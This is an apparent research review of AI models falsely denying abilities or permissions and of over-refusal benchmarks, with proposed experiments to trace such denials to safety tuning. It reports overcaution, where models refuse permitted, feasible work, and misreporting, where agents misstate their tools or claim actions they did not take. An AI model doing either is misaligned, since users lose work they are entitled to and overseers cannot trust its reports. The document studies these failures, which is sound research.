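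BAGEL-Canvas probably could not tell feasible requests from infeasible ones at all. It refused 21.3 per cent of feasible requests and 16.0 per cent of infeasible ones, so its d′ is z(0.160) − z(0.213) = −0.99 + 0.80, or about −0.2. Taken literally, that means it recognised infeasible requests slightly worse than random guessing would. But material changes, such as repainting a car, account for 31 of its 56 extra refusals of feasible requests. In the other six categories combined, it refused 17.6 per cent of feasible and 14.8 per cent of infeasible requests, a gap that chance could explain.

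The reminder raised the refusal of infeasible requests in all eight models, but the models with the largest increases also refused many feasible ones. BAGEL's refusal of infeasible requests rose from zero to 55.0 per cent, but with the reminder it also refused 28.9 per cent of feasible requests. UniREdit-BAGEL refused only 0.1 per cent of feasible requests with the reminder, up from 0.0 per cent, but it also refused only 5.2 per cent of infeasible ones. Its d′ of 1.5 is less impressive than it looks because it depends on a single refusal among 1,050 feasible requests.

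Not all of these refusals are false denials, because Shi and colleagues call a request feasible if any valid edit exists, even one that the model cannot produce. BAGEL-Canvas completed only 9.8 per cent of the feasible edits without the reminder, so when it wrongly said that an edit had no solution, it usually could not have made the edit anyway. A tester could count false denials by taking only the edits that each model completed without the reminder and checking how many it refused with the reminder.

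The researchers also trained UniREdit-BAGEL on 38,224 pairs of feasible and infeasible requests. Without a reminder, the trained model refused 93.0 per cent of infeasible requests and 0.8 per cent of feasible ones, a d′ of about 3.9. When they replaced the explanations in the training refusals with generic statements, it refused 80.1 per cent of infeasible requests and 1.5 per cent of feasible ones. Each figure comes from one training run. Even so, training a model to refuse need not make it deny feasible tasks, at least when the examples show which requests are feasible and which are not.

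### When false denials count as systematic

False denials are systematic if they occur more often than sampling noise would explain, cluster in an identifiable class of requests, and persist when the requests are reworded.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of the false denial rate. If a model makes 5 false denials in 100 independent attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 per cent. Ten attempts at each of ten actions provide less information than one attempt at each of 100 actions, because a model tends to treat the same action alike each time. Comparing two training runs requires a larger sample than measuring one. The measured rate must also exceed the labelling error. If a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of good replies as denials, a model that never denies anything will appear to make about ten denials in 1,000 attempts.

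*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example for the clustering test, drawn from over-refusal. DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64 per cent of harmless requests for fictional characters' private details, none of the requests for definitions, and an average of 12.8 per cent across twelve types of request. Testers can always find some cluster if they search long enough, so they should identify the class using one half of the requests and confirm it on the other half. If a model denies everything at the same rate, the class is all requests of the kind tested.

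The rewording test shows whether the denials depend on the action or on one particular sentence. For the clock, testers could try "What time is it?", "How late is it now?" and "Please give me the current time". They cannot include the wording that proved feasibility, because it was chosen as one the model complies with. If the denials depend on the action, the denial rate should stay high across ordinary phrasings, though it may vary between them.

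Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to distinguish caution from a preference for the word "no". Most of the models they tested said no too often when asked whether an action was wise, even when the question was rephrased. The researchers then asked whether the action was a mistake, so that "no" meant approval. For four of 16 models, most of the apparent caution was a preference for "no", while the other twelve stayed cautious.

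BAGEL-Canvas wrongly refused far more often than noise would explain, and its wrong refusals were concentrated in material changes, where the rate was 44.0 per cent. But Shi and colleagues tested only one wording of the reminder, so we don't yet know whether the pattern holds for other wordings.

### Deciding which replies are denials

The cheapest way to label replies is keyword matching, in which a program searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page reports results from a fixed classifier of this kind on a sample of 300 over-refusal prompts. The classifier always gives the same reply the same label, and the lab kept the raw replies so that others could grade them again. But a keyword search misses denials in unexpected words, and it can't show whether a claim such as "I have no access" is true.

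Language models make better judges, at least for a narrow question. Shi and colleagues used Kimi-K3 to decide whether a reply said that an edit was impossible. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98.5 per cent of 200 replies. It was wrong about two of the 100 replies it had marked as refusals and one of the 100 it had not. Even that rate of missed refusals would matter when refusals are rare. The judge found one refusal among UniREdit-BAGEL's 1,050 replies to feasible requests, but at that rate it would have missed about ten others.

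Judges do worse on harder questions. Muhamed and colleagues used language models to check whether altered questions were valid test items. Infeasible twins need the same kind of check. On one of their two benchmarks, models approved 91.0 per cent of their own questions and 82.1 per cent of those written by others. Cohen's kappa between some judges was as low as 0.061, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore kept only items that every judge approved.

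Human labels are also imperfect. Shi and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on 92.0 per cent of refusal judgments, but von Recum and colleagues got far less agreement when they asked people for the reason behind a refusal. Categories designed for refusals can also be wrong for false denials. Yuan and colleagues labelled replies by hand because they found them too varied for a program. They counted a model's statement that it does not know a fictional character's passport number as a partial refusal, but that statement is true, so it is not a false denial.

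It helps to label replies in two steps. First, a judge or annotator decides only whether the reply claims that the action is impossible, claims that it is not allowed, or does neither. The policy notes, tool log and proof of feasibility then determine whether the claim is false. Requests for clarification need their own label because standard evaluations often count them as refusals, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

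### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

The two best-known tests of over-refusal were built to measure whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, not to show that a denied action was permitted and feasible. *XSTest* (2023) contains such safe prompts, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. An example from Yuan and colleagues' similar benchmark is "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?", whose unsafe version replaces the lights with a person. *XSTest* concludes from its results that models react too strongly to certain words. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) generated safe prompts of this kind automatically and on a much larger scale. It has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

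Because both include requests that a model should refuse, researchers can calculate d′ and c from them. Gupta and Tanwisuth did this for 13 models, using XSTest and a set of harmful requests. Every model refused more readily (c) when its instructions stressed refusal than when they stressed answering, while its ability to separate safe from unsafe requests (d′) changed much less. A model could separate these requests perfectly and still be unable to identify which tools it has.

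Neither benchmark checks feasibility in an environment with tools. The tester sends a text prompt and reads the reply, and the model has no command line, files or search engine that it could use or wrongly deny having. This hardly matters for most prompts, such as how to untangle lights, because any capable model can answer them. But a safe prompt can still ask for something infeasible. Yuan and colleagues' safe prompts include a request for Harry Potter's social security number, which no model can supply without inventing one.

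Some replies to these prompts contain false claims. *XSTest* reports that one version of Llama 2 called questions such as how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful", while another version answered them readily. The standard score would count the first version's reply as a refusal like any other.

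## What has been observed in models in use

Researchers write benchmark prompts to provoke refusals, so XSTest scores don't measure how often people encounter false denials in everyday products. Evidence from actual use is less systematic and includes a few closely documented conversations, a large collection of user complaints, and tests of commercial models through the interfaces that customers use. Researchers have also measured the opposite error, in which a model promises something it can't do.

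### Six denials of a clock

The exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for the time was the third of six that one user recorded between 1 and 10 January 2026. In the first, Claude said it had no real-time clock and knew only the date. When the user objected, it checked and admitted it was wrong. Minutes later the user asked for the time in a new conversation, and Claude again denied having a clock. After the user mentioned the earlier conversation, Claude found that conversation with a search tool but still gave only a partial answer.

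The user then saved a note in Claude's memory, telling it to check its available tools whenever it was inclined to say it could not do something. This note was in context for the other four exchanges. In the web-search exchange, Claude checked a tool, but the wrong one. On 9 January it denied having real-time data until the user pointed it to `date`. Early on 10 January, while helping the user write up these denials, it gave the wrong date and said it had no way to know the time of day. About half an hour later it discussed the note sensibly, but when the user asked the time, it again denied having a clock.

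In four of the six exchanges, Claude went on to read the clock in the same conversation, which proves that it could. The user's record doesn't show this for the second and last exchanges, but Claude had the same command line in both, so those are very probably false denials too. The denials recurred on different days and in response to different wordings. This is good evidence of a pattern for this one request to this one product, but it can't be used to estimate how often the denials happen, because the user recorded only the denials.

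The user suggested that "I don't have real-time access" is a stock phrase, true of most language models, that Claude produces before taking its instructions into account. This guess rests partly on Claude's own account of its mistake, which nobody can check. The user also acknowledged other possibilities, such as Claude overlooking the description of its command line in very long instructions.

The note's wording and the conversation around it may help explain why it failed. Paturi and colleagues recovered most lost answers with a short instruction that stated a fact about the tools. The user's note instead required Claude to notice an inclination first, and it included a statement that it was unproven. By 10 January the conversation was also about clock denials, and a model trained to continue text may repeat a sentence that keeps coming up. A note such as "run `date` to get the time" would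 have been a better test of whether instructions can prevent the denial.

### A model that would not judge its provider

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes denials that are much harder to check than the one about the clock, where anyone can see that `date` works. In December 2025, Lee held an 86-turn conversation in Korean with a commercial model, called "Model-Z" in the paper, and gave each turn one of three codes. *Normal performance* means the model did the task without citing a policy limit. *Functional refusal* means it called a task unavailable or impossible although the task was logically within its abilities. *Meta-narrative* means it described its own role, design or rules.

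Normal performance was the most common code in roughly the first 30 turns. In three of those turns, the model analysed the market for AI recruitment start-ups in Korea and concluded that a platform replacing the whole hiring process had almost no chance. The other two codes became more common as questions about the model's provider accumulated, and towards the end they alternated as the most frequent.

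Lee discusses 18 turns in detail and identifies six as functional refusals. In one, the user suggested that the model was not allowed to judge its provider negatively. The model said that it could not see internal documents and was restricted from judging whether its own company acted legally. But it also said that judging was not forbidden and that it simply had no basis for a judgment. The model therefore claimed both inability and prohibition in the same turn, and the two claims contradict each other.

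Lee calls this pattern *learned incapacity*, by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals that have suffered something they could not control stop trying even when they could succeed. The paper considers three other explanations:

- A filter might react to the provider's name. Lee replies that paraphrases without the name led to similar refusals.
- The model might really lack the information. Lee replies that it speculated freely about other companies without seeing their internal documents.
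- The provider might have made the model cautious to avoid legal trouble. Lee accepts that this may be part of the story and regards it as compatible with learned incapacity.

The second explanation is stronger than Lee allows, because the tasks were different. Public information is enough to judge a market for recruitment software, but not to establish whether a company trained its model to push customers towards a paid product, as the user was asking. Some of the six refusals also look like true statements. In one, the model said it could not confirm from the inside whether it had special guidelines about its provider. In another, it told the user that he had described its behaviour and had not found a way to manipulate its internals. A fairer comparison would ask the model for the same analysis of its provider and a competitor, based on the same kind of public evidence.

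Late in the conversation, Lee came closest to proving feasibility. The model refused to say what purpose its earlier replies implied, but when Lee asked the same about the fictional Model-Z, it answered that Model-Z's goal was "not trust, but reliance". This shows that the model could produce an answer, but not that the answer had any basis. Lee had pointed out contradictions and demanded explanations for many turns, and a model under that pressure may well say what the user seems to want.

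Lee also fits a mathematical model to the conversation, based on the gap G = A − C between the pressure to obey policy (A) and the language model's competence (C). The underlying tendency to refuse is 1/(1 + e^(−βG)), where β is a positive constant, so it rises from near 0 to near 1 as pressure grows relative to competence. But Lee does not measure A or C independently and infers G from the codes, so a high G during refusals does not explain them.

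One result is circular. Lee chose a smoothing setting that made the predicted probability of meta-narrative average about 0.5 on turns coded as meta-narrative, then interpreted values near 0.5 as a sign that such replies arise at a point of transition. The paper acknowledges that the choice of setting was interpretive.

The conversation cannot show how common such denials are either, since Lee selected sessions because they contained this kind of refusal. Lee was also both the user and the analyst. The paper presents the case as a demonstration of a method and makes no causal claim about training, although its title mentions RLHF.

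### Complaints from people who use agents

User complaints cover far more people. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and looked for cases where an AI agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. A language model found 6,623 such excerpts in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. It placed 204 excerpts, or 3.1 per cent, under "tooling misrepresentation", meaning that the agent gave a false account of its tools or capabilities.

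This category includes both denying having a tool that is available and claiming to have one that isn't. Mittal and colleagues don't report how many there were of each, so the number of denials could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all 204. Both examples they print are denials. In one, an agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. In the other, an assistant said it could only view calendar events, not create them, and then created one a few messages later.

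These two examples are weaker evidence than the clock cases. The first is a paraphrase of a post, and it doesn't show whether the connector had permission to send mail. The second is a scenario that a language model wrote for a survey, based on several real posts. The assistant in it clearly makes a false denial, but no single user reported that exact exchange.

There could be more denials than these 204 excerpts, because some appear under other headings. In the printed example for "environment misrepresentation", a category with 213 excerpts, an assistant had discussed a research paper in the user's project folder. When the user asked it to check an equation, it said that it could see no PDF there and would have to search the web. If the file was readable, this was also a false claim of inability. In a check against human labels, the sorting program also missed on average about a third of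 what the annotators had found, although 95 per cent of the labels it assigned were right.

By comparison, 679 excerpts concerned agents that misreported their own actions, for example by saying that they had updated a file when they had not. That is more than three times as many as in the whole tooling category. People post about what annoys them, so this does not mean that overclaiming is three times as common. Mittal and colleagues warn against using their counts as estimates of frequency, and they compared the counts with a survey of 73 experienced users, who were asked which failures they had met. Between 14 and 17 people judged each category. The survey's ranking of the categories had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

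Reddit posts may understate false denials in particular. Survey participants rated tooling misrepresentation as one of the least serious failures, at 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5, and people may seldom post about problems they consider minor. A user who believes a false denial will not report it. The researchers also excluded plain question-and-answer chatbots and complaints that a model was not good enough at a task, which a user who believed a false "I can't" might have made.

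### Refusals of biology prompts

Tests of commercial models through their usual interfaces give rates of refusal but not of false denial. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 leading models in May 2026 on questions from biological research. The benchmark, which is different from the one of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues, has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same and varies only the risk, from benign through borderline to *dual-use*, meaning work that could serve both research and weapons.

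Given the same prompts, one model refused outright 0.1 per cent of the time and another 94.6 per cent. These figures include refusals of dual-use prompts, some of which a developer may reasonably forbid, so they do not measure over-refusal. But a third of the prompts are benign, and the most cautious model refused all but about 5 per cent of the full set. Even if every prompt it did not refuse was benign, it still refused more than four-fifths of the benign ones.

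A model that refuses more prompts is not necessarily better at recognising danger. The researchers measured recognition with Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of legitimate prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that it had mainly become more likely to refuse legitimate ones.

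Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as through others. The study covered few models, so the estimate is very uncertain, and the more cautious of their two confidence intervals runs from 5.7 to 77.6. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8 per cent received the same reason code, "safety policy". The researchers think this reflects a few standard refusal messages attached to the route by which requests reach the model, rather than a judgment by the model about each case. If they are right, many of these refusals may not come from the model's training.

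The reason code also suggests that these refusals were rarely false inability claims. Some could be false prohibition claims, if the reply wrongly told a researcher that the rules forbid a benign question. The code doesn't show whether this happened, because it records how the researchers classified the refusal, which may differ from what the user read.

Counting outright refusals also misses any false denials in replies that fall between refusing and helping. On dual-use prompts, nine of 18 models gave some help along with hedging.

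### Promises that no tool can keep

Models also make the opposite mistake of promising actions they cannot perform. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to requests for something to be done later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A chatbot without a scheduler does not run again until the user writes, so it cannot keep a promise such as "I'll remind you."

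The researchers put 293 such requests to each model in five set-ups. The first had no tools, and the second had basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing a request to human staff. The same request for a reminder is therefore feasible in one set-up and infeasible in some of the others.

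Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies when they had no tools and nobody had told them so. They either promised something they could not do or falsely reported that it was already done, as in "Reminder set". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent, but it also labelled every reply, including its own. Even with the right tool available, every model sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool.

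These rates come from a test and do not measure how often the failures happen in daily use. The researchers searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for suitable requests, but could use none of the candidates because people had asked for text, not for later action. They instead took requests from voice-assistant commands, customer-support messages and their own templates. The human check showed reasonably good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on the final labels, and the automatic labels tended to overcount failures.

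Tang and colleagues also tried to reduce the empty promises. Telling the open models that they could not act between messages nearly halved the failures where the request was impossible. A stricter instruction to either call the right tool or say no removed most failures but caused the most over-refusal of any fix they tried. A separate program that checked each reply and had the faulty ones rewritten removed even more failures and caused less over-refusal. So trying to stop a model from overclaiming can make it decline things it could do, even without safety tuning.

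### Does a general bias towards denial fit?

The four open models made false promises or claims in almost half of their replies to impossible requests, which does not fit a general bias towards denial. Models with such a bias would deny many things they can do and seldom promise things they can't. In signal-detection terms, they would have a low criterion (c) for every kind of request.

GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate does not rule out a bias that exists only in the largest commercial models. Claude Opus 4.7 is a better test of that possibility because Liu and colleagues measured both how often it wrongly stopped and how often it wrongly went ahead on matched tasks. Without extra instructions, its criterion was almost exactly neutral, so the two errors were about equally common. But the same model became worse at telling legitimate biology questions from dangerous ones, apparently by refusing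 more of the legitimate ones. Its readiness to refuse therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject.

Another possible explanation is that models do not reliably keep track of their tools and information. Such a model will make both errors, sometimes in the same reply, as Claude did on 10 January when it denied having access to the time and confidently gave the wrong date.

A third possibility is that models learn a typical answer for each kind of request. Chatbots have usually had to say they lack real-time information, while human assistants usually agree when asked for a reminder. A model that copied both habits would deny having a clock when it has one and promise reminders it can't set. This explanation fits the clock cases and the empty promises better than a general bias does, but the two kinds of error were seen in different models, so the comparison is only rough.

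An experiment on a single model could separate these explanations. Testers would ask it for the time, a reminder and an email, each with and without the necessary tool. If the model has a general bias, it should deny too often for all three requests. If it is poor at telling whether it has the tool, adding or removing the tool should make little difference to its answers. If it is following learned habits, the tool should again make little difference, but the usual answer should vary by request, so that the model denies it can tell the time and promises to set the reminder.

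False denials do occur in commercial products, and at least one recurs reliably enough to count as a pattern. Their overall frequency is unknown because the complaints do not include a count of successful requests, and the biology test measured refusals rather than false denials. Providers could estimate the frequency from their own logs by sampling replies in which the model says it lacks a tool and checking whether that tool was attached to the conversation. Even a precise rate would not identify the cause, because nobody who made these observations varied the models' training.

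## What it takes to show that training is the cause

Safety tuning causes false denials if the same model would make fewer of them had its developer left the safety tuning out. The same test applies to preference optimisation and to any other ingredient of training. The quantity to estimate is a difference between two false denial rates:

effect = R(with the ingredient) − R(without the ingredient)

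If a model falsely denies 3 per cent of permitted, feasible actions after safety tuning, and would have denied 1 per cent without it, the tuning adds 2 percentage points. Users and outside testers see only the 3 per cent, so they cannot tell how much of it the tuning caused.

An experimenter can copy a model and train each copy differently. This comes much closer to the ideal comparison than a drug trial does, because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But two copies trained on the same data can still turn out differently, because the order of the examples is random, as are sometimes the starting values of added parameters. Each R is therefore an average over many training runs.

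A study also needs to define "without safety training". A developer who removes 10,000 safety examples could train on less data or replace them with 10,000 other examples, and the two models may behave differently. The effect of safety training also depends on the requests and tools in the test. It could be large for questions about the time and zero for arithmetic.

### Why released models rarely reveal the effect

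The easiest comparison is between a base model and the assistant built from it, but base models do not reliably follow the chat format. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave base models the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's in chat models. This worked for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the markers. A base model that produces nonsense makes no false denials, so their absence would not show that later training introduced them.

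Base models also refuse more than many researchers assumed. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), for example, states that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but Kissane and colleagues found that three base models refused 48 per cent of such requests on average, against 90 per cent for the matching chat models. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests.

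The standing instructions can matter as much as the training. In the comments below that post, one contributor described testing Pythia 12B, an older base model, on harmful requests. In a plain user-and-assistant format, it refused 13 per cent of them. After the contributor added two sentences describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them. In some of these refusals, the model claimed that it didn't understand or wasn't capable. These were not false denials, because the requests were harmful, but the model had learned to claim inability without any chat training.

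Commercial assistants come with long instructions, and often with filters, that customers cannot see or remove. To compare the training of two models, a researcher has to run both directly, with the same instructions and no filter.

Vendors also change many things between one model and the next. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking had different kinds of safety training, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) notes that they also differ in architecture, training data and overall capability. The researchers therefore trained a second pair of models that differed only in the method of safety training. This is a much better comparison, but it cannot show what safety training adds, because both models had it.

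Comparing openly published training stages has the same problem, as Olmo 3 showed. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports much more refusal in an OLMo model after SFT than before it, but warns that this difference does not isolate the effect of any stage.

Some training examples may have been true when they were written but have since become false. Suppose a developer pays people to write replies for an assistant without web search, and many of the replies say "I have no internet access". The developer later adds a search tool but keeps training on the old replies, so the model learns to say something false. If the old replies and the safety examples are used in the same round of training, researchers can't separate their effects by comparing the model before and after that round.

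Older assistants' disclaimers can also reach a model through its pretraining text. Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B because its web data predate ChatGPT's release. LLaMA 1 7B still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements. The two newer base models often refused in the style of a chatbot, perhaps because their pretraining text contained ChatGPT's replies. Commenters suggested that filtered or synthetic pretraining data could also explain this.

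Fine-tuning data can contain refusals even if nobody intended it as safety data. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) estimates that about 0.1 per cent of the replies in OpenOrca, a popular set of instruction data distilled from larger models, are explicit refusals. The researchers suppressed refusals in a model and then fine-tuned it on OpenOrca, which brought back much of the refusing. An experimenter who used OpenOrca to train a model "without safety data" would therefore still be teaching it to refuse.

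Training can also remove an ability, which makes a denial of that ability true. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. When they did the safety training first, the models refused harmful requests well but lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. If such a model says that it can't solve an equation, it may be right, even though training would have caused the denial.

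Striking conversations cannot replace a comparison either. Lee could not put the same questions to a version of the model without RLHF, and that version might have made the same denials.

### The skipped puzzles

An experiment posted on an online forum combines several of these problems. The author gave chatbots 20 extremely hard puzzles, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. When the models had to answer, they attempted every puzzle. When the author let them skip up to ten for zero points, most of the tuned models skipped two or three, although a guess could only have raised their score. A base Llama model skipped none. The author concluded that RLHF teaches models to avoid failure, even when this works against the goal they were given.

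The base model's result is the weakest part of this argument. To use a skip, a model has to understand the rules and treat skipping as an option. A base model may simply continue the text with something that looks like an answer. In that case it would never skip, regardless of its attitude to failure. The author doesn't say how base Llama was prompted or whether its answers were serious attempts.

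The tuned models had undergone both instruction tuning and RLHF. The author acknowledges this but uses "RLHF" for both, considering it the more likely source of the effect. A chatbot called Monday, whose training the author did not know, skipped nothing either. The author takes this as support for the theory, guessing that Monday was trained differently, but Monday could equally be a tuned model that does not show the effect.

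Skipping was also a very small mistake. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of solving each puzzle, skipping three would lower its expected score by 0.03 points. The offer of ten skips may have suggested that the author expected the model to use some, and a model trained to follow instructions would be more likely to act on that suggestion. This would also explain why models skipped more when the author offered more skips. The author rejects the idea that models copied a human habit, because the base model did not show that habit, but this argument again assumes that the base model understood the game.

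A fairer test would train two copies of one base Llama to follow ordinary instructions, then apply preference optimisation to only one of them. If that copy skipped more puzzles across repeated training runs, preference optimisation would be the likely cause. But skipping is not a false denial, because the rules allow it and a skip contains no claim about what the model can do. Attempting a puzzle also does not prove that the model could solve it.

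### A matched experiment

To test false denials directly, experimenters need a starting model with published pretraining data, preferably with few chatbot conversations in it. They first teach this model the chat format with a short round of SFT on ordinary instructions, having removed every refusal and disclaimer they can find from the data. They then make copies of the model and train each one differently. All the copies can already hold a conversation, so none of them has the base model's problem with the chat format.

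The experimenters use a *factorial design*, training four versions of the model with safety examples, preference optimisation, both or neither. They also train a fifth version with both but without "cannot" examples, which are training replies in which the assistant says it lacks a tool, a skill or a piece of information. The false denial rates in the table are invented.

| Version | Safety examples | Preference optimisation | "Cannot" examples | Invented false denial rate (%) |
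|---|---|---|---|---|
| R00 | No | No | Yes | 1.0 |
| R10 | Yes | No | Yes | 2.0 |
| R01 | No | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| R11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| R11, no "cannot" | Yes | Yes | No | 1.8 |

Every version should have the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. The experimenters replace any safety or "cannot" examples they leave out with ordinary requests and helpful replies of similar length. For the versions without preference optimisation, they continue SFT on the preferred replies alone for the same number of steps, so that those versions are also trained on the preferred text and lack only the comparison with a rejected reply.

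The experimenters also need to screen the preference pairs. If the pairs include harmful prompts with refusals marked as preferred, even the versions without safety examples will get safety tuning. Any preferred reply that says the model can't do something, whether or not that is true, counts as a "cannot" example and has to be removed from the fifth version's training data.

A further control can show whether a change comes from the preferences or just from more training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used random rewards as a control in reinforcement learning on a model that reasons in Greek. The share of replies that lacked the requested answer format fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent when correct answers were rewarded, but stayed about the same with random rewards. Similarly, experimenters using DPO could randomly swap the "preferred" and "rejected"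 labels.

Every version then gets the same test, with the same tools and instructions and no outside filter. The test should include infeasible twins of the feasible tasks, and the people or programs that label the replies should have no information about which version wrote them.

The four main rates show whether the two ingredients reinforce each other. This *interaction* is the effect of safety examples with preference optimisation minus their effect without it:

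(R11 − R01) − (R10 − R00) = (4.5 − 1.5) − (2.0 − 1.0) = 2.0 percentage points

In this invented case, safety examples add 1 point on their own and 3 points when preference optimisation follows. Preference optimisation shows the same interaction, adding 0.5 points without safety examples and 2.5 with them. An outsider who compared only R00 with R11 would see a rise of 3.5 points and could not tell which ingredient caused it.

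The fifth version could change what a developer should do. Removing the "cannot" examples from the full recipe lowers the invented rate by 2.7 points, and removing the safety examples lowers it by 3.0. Together these reductions exceed the whole rate of 4.5, so the rate can't be divided into a separate share for each ingredient. The numbers would suggest that the "cannot" examples teach a habit and that the other training strengthens it. The developer could then correct those examples and keep the safety tuning, as long as the model still recognised the infeasible twins.

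Researchers should publish all four rates, because an interaction can depend on the scale. If R00, R10, R01 and R11 were 1, 2, 1.5 and 3 per cent, safety examples would double the rate with or without preference optimisation. There would then be no interaction on a ratio scale, but the formula would still give 0.5 percentage points.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* estimates how the effect of DPO on refusals of harmful requests depends on earlier pretraining. After SFT, the copies whose pretraining had ended with safety text refused at almost the same rate as those whose pretraining had ended with ordinary web text. Identical DPO then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web-text copies and by 24.0 points in the safety-text copies, averaged over three training runs. The interaction between pretraining and DPO is therefore 8.2 points, which testing only before DPO would not have revealed.

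An experiment that starts from a single checkpoint may still give a result that doesn't hold for other models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applied DPO to three models that answer questions about images. In one test condition, their refusal rates afterwards were 31.1, 40.4 and 88.7 per cent.

The starting model may even matter more than the later data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate is restated as a death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three runs per combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. To find out whether false denials follow this pattern, experimenters would need to repeat the design from at least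 one other starting model.

### How many requests and training runs

False denials may be rare, and small differences between rare events take many observations to detect. For two versions with rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of requests needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The value 0.84 gives 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To distinguish 0.5 per cent from 1.0 per cent:

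n = 7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

If one version falsely denied about 0.5 per cent of requests and the other about 1 per cent, testing each on 4,700 requests would yield only about 24 and 47 false denials. Distinguishing 5 per cent from 10 per cent takes about 430 requests for each version. Experimenters with a small budget could therefore begin with a class of requests that models often deny, such as questions about the time, though the result would apply only to that class.

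The requests also have to be independent, and repeating a request adds less information than testing a new one. Suppose testers try each of 470 requests ten times, and attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.5. Each group of ten is then worth only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent attempts, so the 4,700 attempts carry as much information as about 855 separate requests. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing model evaluations, cites work showing that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, which ignore this correlation. When the standard error is three times as large, reaching the same precision takes nine times as much data.

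Giving every version the same requests usually makes comparisons more precise, because some requests are harder for all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons. But an interaction combines the errors of four rates instead of two, so detecting one takes roughly twice as many requests per version as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

Testing a model on more requests cannot make up for too few training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the *seed*, the number that sets the random choices in training. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. The margin of error usually quoted for a test of 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points either way, accounts only for the choice of questions.

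They then calculated how many runs a reliable comparison would have needed. If s is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect, the number of runs for each version at 90 per cent power is:

k = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ]²

With s at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 runs per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. Their budget did not cover either number of runs.

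Refusal rates also vary between runs, by amounts that differ across studies. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* ran one condition five times and found a standard deviation of 1.1 points in the refusal rate. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes and found differences of up to 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest. Over-refusal varied more between seeds than the other measures did.

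A difference between two runs can also come from too small a test. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same configuration differed by 20 percentage points in refusal rate, but the test had only ten prompts, so the difference was two replies.

A standard formula separates these two sources of error. If experimenters train a version k times and test each run on n fresh requests, the standard error of its average rate p is:

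√[s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)]

Testing a run on more requests reduces the sampling error within that run but not the variation between runs. Suppose the true rate of false denials averages 1 per cent and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. One run tested on 4,700 requests estimates that average with a standard error of about 0.33 points. Testing the same run on 47,000 requests reduces the standard error only to 0.30 points, while testing five runs on 4,700 requests each reduces it to 0.15.

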